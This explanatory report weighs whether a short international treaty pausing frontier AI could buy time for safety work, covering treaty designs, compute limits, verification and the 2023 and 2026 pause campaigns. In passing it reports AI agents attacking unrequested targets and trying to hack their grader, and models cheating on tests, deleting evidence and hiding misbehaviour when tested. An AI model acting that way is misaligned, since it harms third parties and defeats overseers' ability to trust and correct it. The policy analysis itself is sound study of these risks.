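# Can a short treaty delay AI catastrophe long enough for durable safety measures to take hold?

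## What a short AI treaty is meant to achieve

A short AI treaty is an international agreement that would halt or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, for months or a few years. It might be short because its text sets an end date, or because a government withdraws or cheats. Most people who want such a treaty worry that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, before anyone knows how to control it. They hope that safety researchers could make use of the extra time.

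### The feared catastrophes

The gravest fear is losing control of an AI system much more capable than its makers, which might pursue goals they never intended and defeat any attempt to correct it or switch it off. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that human extinction could plausibly follow, either because the AI wanted to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of goals that took no account of human survival. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt. They also list misuse, such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks, and war, which could break out if AI undermined nuclear deterrence and gave some government a reason to strike first. They put loss of control in a class of its own because they think humanity could probably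 survive the other dangers.

Nobody has measured how likely these outcomes are, and judgments differ widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at the main AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75% in a worked example of unrestrained development.

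The belief that safety work lags behind is based on how developers build these systems. An automated training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but no one can read off from those numbers why the model made a given choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, therefore proceeds largely by trial and error. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still use prompts to get around models' safeguards, and that models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

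In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, added two newer worries. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had begun to help build its successors. He also described an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic harm.

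AI can also speed up safety research. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts on that help but still thinks that, even if AI does most of the alignment work, someone has to allow enough time for it before the next, more dangerous system arrives.

### What a treaty could restrict

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, is the easiest thing to restrict. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, so governments could cap the calculation used in any one training run and require owners to keep large groups of chips in data centres that inspectors visit. These inspections are one form of verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement.

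A cap on training compute would not stop progress, though, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, which yield a stronger model from the same number of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that AI would keep improving under a compute limit alone, even one below what developers commonly use. Some draft treaties, including the one by Scher and colleagues, therefore also forbid certain kinds of research, but this research would be much harder for inspectors to observe than a building full of chips.

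Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, found that they disagreed about what "pause" meant. In this report, a pause is a stop to the advance of frontier capability. People can keep using existing models, and safety research can continue. A slowdown lets capability advance, but more slowly. Amodei's "pacing" is a slowdown, since he says it does not mean halting training.

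A treaty could in principle slow AI companies in both signatory countries in several ways. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's options. Regulators could reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models stronger. They could make a company wait nine months before using a new model in its own AI research. Or they could cap the risk each company poses, for example at a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors judge whether the company stays under the cap.

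A ban goes further than a pause or a slowdown because it makes building superintelligence illegal. Miotti (2026) calls for one in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In practice, whether a measure is a ban or a long pause depends on the terms for lifting it. Scher and colleagues want a halt until developers can proceed safely, potentially for decades. An agreement can also contain what Finke calls a relaxation condition, under which the restrictions loosen once the parties agree that someone has met a specified test.

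Countries could slow down without a treaty, but not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains how a country six months behind could need a year to catch up. A follower learns partly by copying the leader, and when the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. A country that wants to pause for longer without losing its lead needs its rivals to pause too.

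### Postponing a risk and removing it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and a treaty delays the work by two years. If researchers learn nothing useful in that time and developers then build what they would have built anyway, the risk is still 50%. If researchers find better ways to train and test the system, the delay could lower the risk to 40%. But if careful developers stop while a less careful one continues and builds it first, the delay could raise the risk to 60%.

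A government deciding whether to sign would not know which of these outcomes it would get. Suppose the risk is 50% without a treaty, 40% if everyone keeps the agreement, and 60% if a less careful developer breaks it and wins. The treaty then lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of that breach is below one half. If the safety research is less fruitful, and two years of compliance bring the risk down only to 48%, the treaty does harm once the chance of a breach exceeds one in six. How likely a breach can be before the treaty does harm therefore depends on how much the researchers learn, and arguments that treat the two separately tend to go wrong.

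A delay can add risk even if nobody cheats. Chips and know-how may pile up while training is paused, so that developers advance in one jump when the restrictions end, with no time to find and fix problems in weaker systems first. This stockpile is called an overhang, and it was one reason nobody in the 2023 debate would defend a plain six-month pause.

Gan, an economist, has put the distinction between postponing and removing into a formula. His model separates two dangers. One comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A pause stops the second danger and leaves the first running. Safety research meanwhile adds to a stock of knowledge that shrinks all later danger. If a month of research shrinks later danger by a fraction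 *m*, the danger still ahead is *A*, and a month of standing still costs *w*, then another month of pause lowers the total when

*m* × *A* > *w*.

When *m* is zero, the left side vanishes and every month of pause only adds *w*, though the increase can be small. In Gan's scenario, which borrows the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, a fruitless year-long pause at the outset would raise the probability of catastrophe to just under 76%. The same pause would add more risk later, when the models already in use are more dangerous. Nobody knows *m*. Gan notes that no one has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, and he fitted his own value to the forecasters' judgments.

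AI risk can be removed only if it depends on what people do. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger varies with how carefully developers train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they are willing to hold it back. The improvement also has to outlast the treaty. Safety knowledge, technical safeguards or institutions provide durable protection if they still lower the risk after the restrictions end. A rule that keeps a dangerous system off the market until the rule expires only postpones the risk.

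### What postponement is worth by itself

Even a delay that makes nothing safer has some value. If the catastrophe is coming, everyone it would have killed lives two years longer. People also get two more years to find out how large the risk really is. Suppose the 50% reflects ignorance, with even odds that the true risk is 10% or 90%. If testing during the delay reveals which, and governments refuse to go ahead in the bad case, the chance of catastrophe drops to 5%, even though nobody has made the system safer. Getting governments to refuse is the hard part. Bostrom (2026) models such tests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and likewise notes that their value depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

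A treaty that delays AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom, a philosopher, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which comes to about 124 million over two years. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, but the patient may die before the operation.

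Which consideration matters more depends heavily on how long people would live if all went well. In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He assumes a catastrophe kills everyone. The last column below applies his formula to the invented risks; the column before it assumes that superintelligence does not lengthen life.

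| Choice | Risk of catastrophe | Average years of life left, no life extension | Average years of life left, 1,400-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50% | 20 | 700 |
| Wait two years, learn nothing | 50% | 21 | 668 |
| Wait two years, research succeeds | 40% | 25 | 801 |
| Wait two years, less careful developer wins | 60% | 17 | 535 |

A delay that doesn't lower the risk gains each person about one year of life on the modest assumption and loses them 32 years on Bostrom's. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about such a delay if they expect different things from success. In both columns, a ten-point change in risk matters more than the delay itself. Even with 1,400-year lives at stake, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 50% to a little under 48%.

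Carlsmith, also a philosopher, sets an even lower bar. He thinks continued delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. The upper end reflects the share of people who die each year, about 0.75%. The lower end reflects his rough figure for the yearly risk that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. The lower figure suits someone who cares mainly about future generations, because those generations lose little if superintelligence comes two years late but everything if it goes wrong. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his calculation, but Carlsmith thinks ignoring them would be a glaring moral omission. He grants that the bar would rise if the world became more dangerous during the delay, for instance because existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

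Most people arguing over a short treaty would accept this arithmetic, but they mostly disagree about which row of the table the world would end up in. Supporters of a short treaty believe that a delay of months or a few years would remove a substantial part of the risk, because researchers now have models worth studying and would know how to use the time. Supporters of a much longer halt think alignment is too far from solved for a few years to be enough, and want governments to stop AI progress for as long as it takes. Sceptics of international agreements expect governments to refuse, or to sign and then cheat, and fear that the attempt would put less careful developers in the lead.

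## The case for a delay of months or a few years

The case for a limited delay rests partly on the idea that the first years of safety work would achieve the most. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, expects researchers to make the easiest discoveries early in a pause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that research could eventually cut the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, and that each year researchers achieve half of the remaining reduction. The first two years would then cut the risk by 22.5 points, and the next eight by only about 7.5 more. Supporters of a longer halt doubt that early progress would be so fast. But if returns do diminish like this, a short treaty would provide most of the benefit of a long one.

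Supporters also want to act while people are paying attention. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the incident that alarmed Amodei. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement on slowing down. This alarm may fade, and a treaty could commit companies to the safety work before it does.

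Some evidence suggests that researchers could use the time well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% in a week. A team of AI agents then closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. So AI can greatly speed up safety research when there is a score to improve, but much of alignment has no agreed score.

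A short commitment should also be easier for governments to accept. If the nearest Chinese company would need six months to a year to catch up with a paused United States, a one-month pause would leave most of the American lead intact even if China cheated from the first day. An open-ended halt would require both governments to trust inspectors for decades. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation (Plan A) could allow ten years for safety work, and a determined US government could secure one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead of two to nine months. A treaty that fell well short of Plan A could still provide more time than a company has by itself.

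If a short treaty works, governments can renew it, and by then they would have inspectors in place and some experience of each other's behaviour. But the prospect of renewal can also make people reluctant to support a treaty, because an end date reassures only those who believe governments will respect it. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten surveyed, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might last much longer than its designers wanted, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that had become permanent.

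The remaining argument is that even a leaky treaty is worth having if it delays catastrophe by two years or so. Carlsmith bases this case on how fast algorithms improve, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that restrictions on compute could probably hold for at least a few years but perhaps not for decades, and that those few years are the most valuable for alignment research. David Manheim argued more generally in the 2023 debate that most treaties do some good even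 when they fall short of their aims. Critics reply that a flawed treaty would restrain only the careful developers and so do more harm than no treaty.

### The six-month letter of 2023

The best-known request for a short pause is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It asked AI companies to go six months without training any model stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Thousands of scientists, business people and public figures signed, but no leading company stopped.

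As Astral Codex Ten explains, the letter calling for a six-month pause was a compromise between different positions, and people signed it to show support for one or another of them. Most participants in the later debate thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped anything. The proposal also had no plan for what governments would do with the time.

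Some campaigners then turned from companies to governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that the letter did not go far enough and called for an international ban on large training runs. The British government hosted a summit on AI safety that autumn, and the campaign group PauseAI wanted such summits to produce a treaty. PauseAI accepts that no country or company will risk its competitive position by pausing for long while others carry on. People who still favoured a short pause began to discuss when it should start.

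### When to pause

Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", in which developers would keep advancing AI until just before it became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals needed to catch up. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last a day or so less than two years.

The reason for waiting is that safety researchers learn more from advanced models. Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, argued in 2023 that theorising before capable models existed had led the field to pursue ideas that failed. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had held up. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes someone who changed their mind more recently. This person thought a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but now thinks an extra six months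 might decide the outcome, after watching AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers.

Suppose AI tools double the speed of safety research today and would multiply it by ten just before AI became dangerous. A six-month pause would then produce the equivalent of one year of unaided research if it happened now, and five years if it happened later. Without a treaty, a company with a small lead therefore has a strong reason to save that lead for later. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that such a company probably minimises the overall risk by accepting some danger of losing control at earlier stages. That leaves it more time to check whether it can safely hand safety work over to AI.

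The same document describes two situations in which an earlier slowdown makes sense. A company with a large lead can stop early and still have time left at the critical stage. And if a rival advances mostly by stealing the leader's models and algorithms, the leader loses almost nothing by slowing down, because there is less for the rival to steal. A treaty that actually stopped rivals would have much the same effect as a large lead, so the case for waiting until the last moment is weaker for governments acting together than for a company acting alone.

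Developers who wait to pause may not recognise the last safe moment to start. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a pause that starts six months late would begin with AI that can complete tasks nearly three times as long. In Gan's model, waiting also makes each month of the pause more dangerous because stronger AI is already in use.

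The risk of cheating gives governments another reason to stop early. A breakout is a secret advance in AI capability by a party that has promised to pause. *AI breakout time* proposes stopping far enough below the danger level that a cheating party would need a long time to reach it, so the others could expect to catch it first. This follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited uranium enrichment so that Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb. That deal later collapsed, but *AI breakout time* attributes the collapse to politics rather than to this part of the design.

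Researchers therefore benefit from a pause close to the danger level, but inspectors need a safety margin below it. How late a treaty could safely start depends on how quickly governments can detect a breakout and respond. They have no system for doing so with AI today, which weakens the case for leaving the pause until the last moment and gives them a reason to settle the terms well in advance.

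### A one-month pause for negotiations

One proposal sets the trigger for a pause in advance. The United States would promise to halt frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed a threshold marking the start of rapid, AI-driven technological progress. A panel of leading experts would decide when that had happened, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and economic indicators.

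During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties. Delegates would discuss limits on further AI development and other problems that fast progress might bring, such as new weapons of mass destruction, competition for resources in space, and threats to democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. The United States would probably still have the final word, because a plan without this would be much harder to get adopted.

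The experts would need to choose a moment before AI could seize power and before any one country became strong enough to ignore the rest. But it should be late enough for politicians to see what was coming, and for AI to help the delegates think through their options.

A fixed trigger would turn a gradual process into an event that politicians and the public could prepare for. Research institutes would have a reason to draft treaties beforehand, just as most of the work on a new country's constitution often happens before the convention meets. The United States would keep its lead as long as that lead was clearly longer than a month. Because its rivals would take part in the negotiations, they would have less reason to steal models or attack data centres.

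One month allows very little technical research, so the plan's value for safety depends mainly on what the delegates agree on. They could extend the convention if they needed more time, and governments that have already paused may accept another month more readily than they would have accepted a year at the start.

The plan suits a speed-up that takes months or a few years. If AI went from useful to overwhelming in weeks, the delegates might arrive too late, although governments could agree beforehand that the pause would begin automatically. If the American lead were only a few months, even a one-month pause might seem too long, and rivals would have that month to steal what they could. The experts might also declare that the threshold had been crossed when no speed-up was under way. If the United States came out of the period far stronger than everyone else, other countries would struggle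 to hold it to the treaties unless the delegates had built in a means of enforcement.

### Who wants the option to pause

In 2026 the companies building frontier AI also began to ask for preparations. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that alignment research and society could keep up. It reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors.

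Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic doesn't think this will be easy, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build the necessary inspections and trust.

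OpenAI, by contrast, emphasized in a report published a day earlier that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. On this view, a pause that companies arranged among themselves would lack authority even if it worked. But Anthropic had not proposed leaving governments out, and within two months both companies had endorsed the same request to Washington.

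In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that appeared on 28 July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

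The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. There were more than 1,300 by 4 August, when the US congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Still, according to a count that thezvi reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Support from SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, was conspicuously missing.

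The statement does not call for a pause now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the statement but thought it understated the danger. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control. thezvi agreed with him on the substance but expected that many fewer people would have signed if the statement had used the word "stop".

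The cautious wording brought together people who want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but opposes a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. The 2023 letter had also attracted people who disagreed, but few of them really wanted the immediate pause it asked for. The 2026 signatories asked only for preparations, which nearly all of them could support, so we can't infer from their signatures how many would back a treaty with a specific start date and length.

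### Why the companies do not simply stop

Critics asked why Anthropic kept competing in an AI race that worried it so much. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who accused Anthropic of asking the government to save people from Anthropic itself. Gary Marcus, a researcher at New York University, said the company was promoting an option it did not plan to use, with its upcoming share sale in mind.

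Anthropic had confidentially filed for that sale days before its June call. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) both report the timing. It is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the warning is correct.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a way for Anthropic to slow AI development on its own. The company with the best model could promise not to use it for frontier research, while giving everyone else access to it. Howard's point was that a company that wanted a slowdown could start immediately, though he did not want one himself. His rule would hold back the leader, but rivals could use its model to catch up and then overtake it. The restriction would then have to apply to the new leader,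 which might never have agreed to it.

Anthropic itself gives a similar reply, that one company could pause immediately but this would mostly change who was in front. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Carlsmith thinks this comparison can make cooperation look harder than it is. Suppose a country believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country is better off racing too. But if the rival slows down, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

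A company's promise to pause if others do is not credible in a true prisoner's dilemma, because the company would gain by breaking it. The promise makes sense in a stag hunt, where each party prefers to pause if the others do but lacks assurance that they have stopped. This need for assurance is why Anthropic emphasizes verification so heavily. Its position can therefore be consistent, although outsiders cannot test the promise until verification exists.

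However, this argument applies only to a complete stop that would make a company lose its place, and companies can do a good deal short of that. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for anyone else. If a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, OpenAI's safety policy also commits it to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the breach may have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. thezvi argues that every leading company underinvests in safety and could move staff and computing power into it now, probably with commercial benefits.

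Even a sincere promise is of little use if one competitor thinks the danger is imaginary. Carlsmith notes that such a competitor would race whatever the others did and see no point in an agreement. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, would never take part. A government can force a company in its own country to comply, which gave the employees a practical reason to take their request to Washington. It would need a treaty, or some form of pressure, to stop a company in another country.

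## The case for a longer halt or slowdown

Some supporters of a treaty consider the current AI race far too dangerous and think a delay of a few months or years would leave the main problem unsolved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt frontier AI development until researchers have solved alignment, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project wants to spread the approach to superintelligence over about ten years, and would let AI grow more capable for part of that time.

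### Why MIRI wants to prepare for decades

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but MIRI fears that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that even engineers who understand how a design works struggle to scale it up enormously without further trial and error. AI developers don't understand their models, and methods that control today's systems may stop working on a system much smarter than the people checking it. An AI that wanted to get rid of its makers would also have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. According to Yudkowsky, the latest models can usually detect when someone is testing them and may try to hide their misbehaviour, for example by cheating on a coding test and then deleting the evidence.

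Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, argue that nobody can be confident about how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can end it early if the problem turns out to be easier. They don't claim that alignment will certainly take decades, and they concede that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race", but think it might not be enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. This is a good argument for an agreement without a fixed end date, but a weaker one for expecting the halt to last decades.

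Using AI to do the alignment research might shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if developers became much more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first AI systems able to do such research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would involve much of the risk that the research is meant to remove. Developers would also need to know that these systems were either trying to help or unable to do harm.

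### Why a partial stop would not be enough

Yudkowsky argues that if governments shut down 5% of AI research, humanity would still die out, only slightly later, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. He doesn't even expect a 5% delay, because the speed of research is not proportional to the number of researchers. He thinks AI differs in this way from carbon emissions, where preventing one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air even if all the others keep running.

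He also thinks that people and companies in the industry are easy to replace. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it down, the owners would appoint someone else. If the owners closed it themselves, the researchers would move to other companies, and those companies would buy the chips.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped but left everyone else alone, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. By this estimate, an agreement between the two would in effect be a short treaty, whatever its stated duration, unless they could recruit or restrain everyone else.

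Yudkowsky accepts that restraining everyone else could require force. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he would want the great powers to warn it to shut the site down, and to destroy the building with conventional weapons if it refused. He doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear strike, but he would want the attack to go ahead despite that risk. He thinks the threat should be public and predictable, so that governments can avoid triggering it, and bluntly worded, because wars have started when a leader misread a warning. MIRI's draft also allows military action against anyone trying to build superintelligence, though only in an emergency or after other measures have failed.

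How reasonable an airstrike on a data centre seems depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so he thinks preventing it is worth risking a nuclear exchange. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could think the airstrike is more dangerous than the data centre, particularly if nobody knew how close the project was to succeeding.

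### What MIRI's draft agreement forbids

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is meant to stop progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, which might lead rapidly to superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised AI for tasks such as driving or medical diagnosis.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros). The limit for further training of an existing model is a tenth of that. Smaller runs, down to 10²² calculations, would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ calculations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The largest legal run would therefore use less than a tenth of the computation GPT-4 used. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows at what level of computation the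 danger begins, and algorithms keep improving.

The draft restricts research on methods that would bring general-purpose AI much closer to superintelligence or make it much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many sites, since both would make cheating harder to detect.

A halt lasting decades would need these rules because algorithms could otherwise improve until a large training run needed only a few chips. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold every year, close to the rate that Carlsmith uses. If that trend continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 16 in just under six years, even without better chips. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 of the advanced chips common in 2025 outside inspected data centres. A single discovery could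 shorten the time further. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope narrow rules will limit the harm, and think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that people who studied existing models might learn enough to build far more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it.

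They answer no to the question in their title. Researchers would probably find cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or someone would get around the ban, and preventing this forever might take draconian control over what people think and do. They also don't want a permanent ban, because they hope humanity's descendants will one day explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

MIRI's preferred solution is to make people smarter. It thinks today's scientists rely too much on trial and error to handle superintelligence correctly the first time. Biotechnology might produce researchers with much better judgment, who would never expect an engineering project to finish on time unless it would. This plan helps explain why MIRI thinks in decades. If it depended on genetic changes before birth, the first of these researchers would need about twenty years to grow up.

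### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story about how governments could handle superintelligence well. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

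The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests as usual.

In 2029 the two governments agree to end the race. China accepts partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. New training stops for about a year while officials negotiate the rules and move almost all AI chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.

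Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies in several countries build stronger models below a common ceiling, which the two governments raise together. The companies must publish their training methods so that outsiders can spot dangerous ones and rivals can catch up without stealing, but they keep the finished models secure. The proposal relies mainly on larger training runs for improvement, rather than better algorithms, because a secret project could copy an algorithm but would struggle to hide enough chips for a huge training run.

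In 2035 the governments stop raising the ceiling. By then AI can match the best human experts while working faster and more cheaply. Its developers don't assume it is trustworthy, so they keep it in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. The AI first helps researchers build AI they can trust not to fake its results. Vast numbers of these trusted systems then work on alignment, perhaps producing a new kind of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about mathematically.

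Development restarts in 2040, once the governments are very confident that they have solved alignment. They give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and anything else a person might use to start a war or seize power, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Soon afterwards, the AI begins building superintelligence. Alexander says this last step happens quickly mainly to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AI advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

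The plan would give people many of the benefits of AI before superintelligence arrives. By the mid-2030s in the story, AI has cured various diseases and economic output can double every year, though only 8% of Americans still have jobs. If expert-level AI can do so much for medicine, a delay from 2035 to 2040 would cause far fewer deaths than Bostrom's comparison of delay to postponed surgery suggests. The comparison is a much stronger objection to MIRI's halt, which would keep AI well below expert level.

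In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A. He and his coauthors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening at all. These are personal judgments, but they show that the plan's own supporters would accept a large risk because they think the alternatives are worse.

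### Could either agreement last?

The AI Futures Project's main objection to a long halt is that it would probably collapse before achieving much. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 deal with Iran only a few years. He therefore wants governments to get what they need from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

Supporters of this approach have also tested such agreements in war games, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. One supporter reports that the agreement often broke down, but gives no figures for how often or how soon. This is only weak evidence that a real agreement would break down, and players may abandon an agreement more readily than governments would.

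Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance that an international slowdown or pause would collapse or be badly weakened within five years at roughly 35–40%, though he is very unsure. If that risk stayed constant, an agreement would have about a 40% chance of remaining effective for ten years and a 6% chance for thirty. Those odds are bad for MIRI's proposal, but they also make Plan A less likely than not to reach 2040 intact. The risk might fall as governments got used to the rules. Lifland suspects that stronger AI would help by making new monitoring technology possible, but he admits that it could also destabilize the agreement.

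Plan A would leave the world in a more dangerous position if it collapsed. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points to the chips countries would accumulate and the powerful software techniques they would know about but had promised not to use. A government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once. Davidson thinks a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, so each government would be tempted to move first in case another did. This extreme overhang of chips and unused techniques would grow during the agreement.

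Kokotajlo agrees that a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Plan A would therefore put new data centres where the rival could easily destroy them. China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia, and if the deal failed, each side would lose the compute it had added. That might work, but a country would have to put much of its economy within reach of its main rival.

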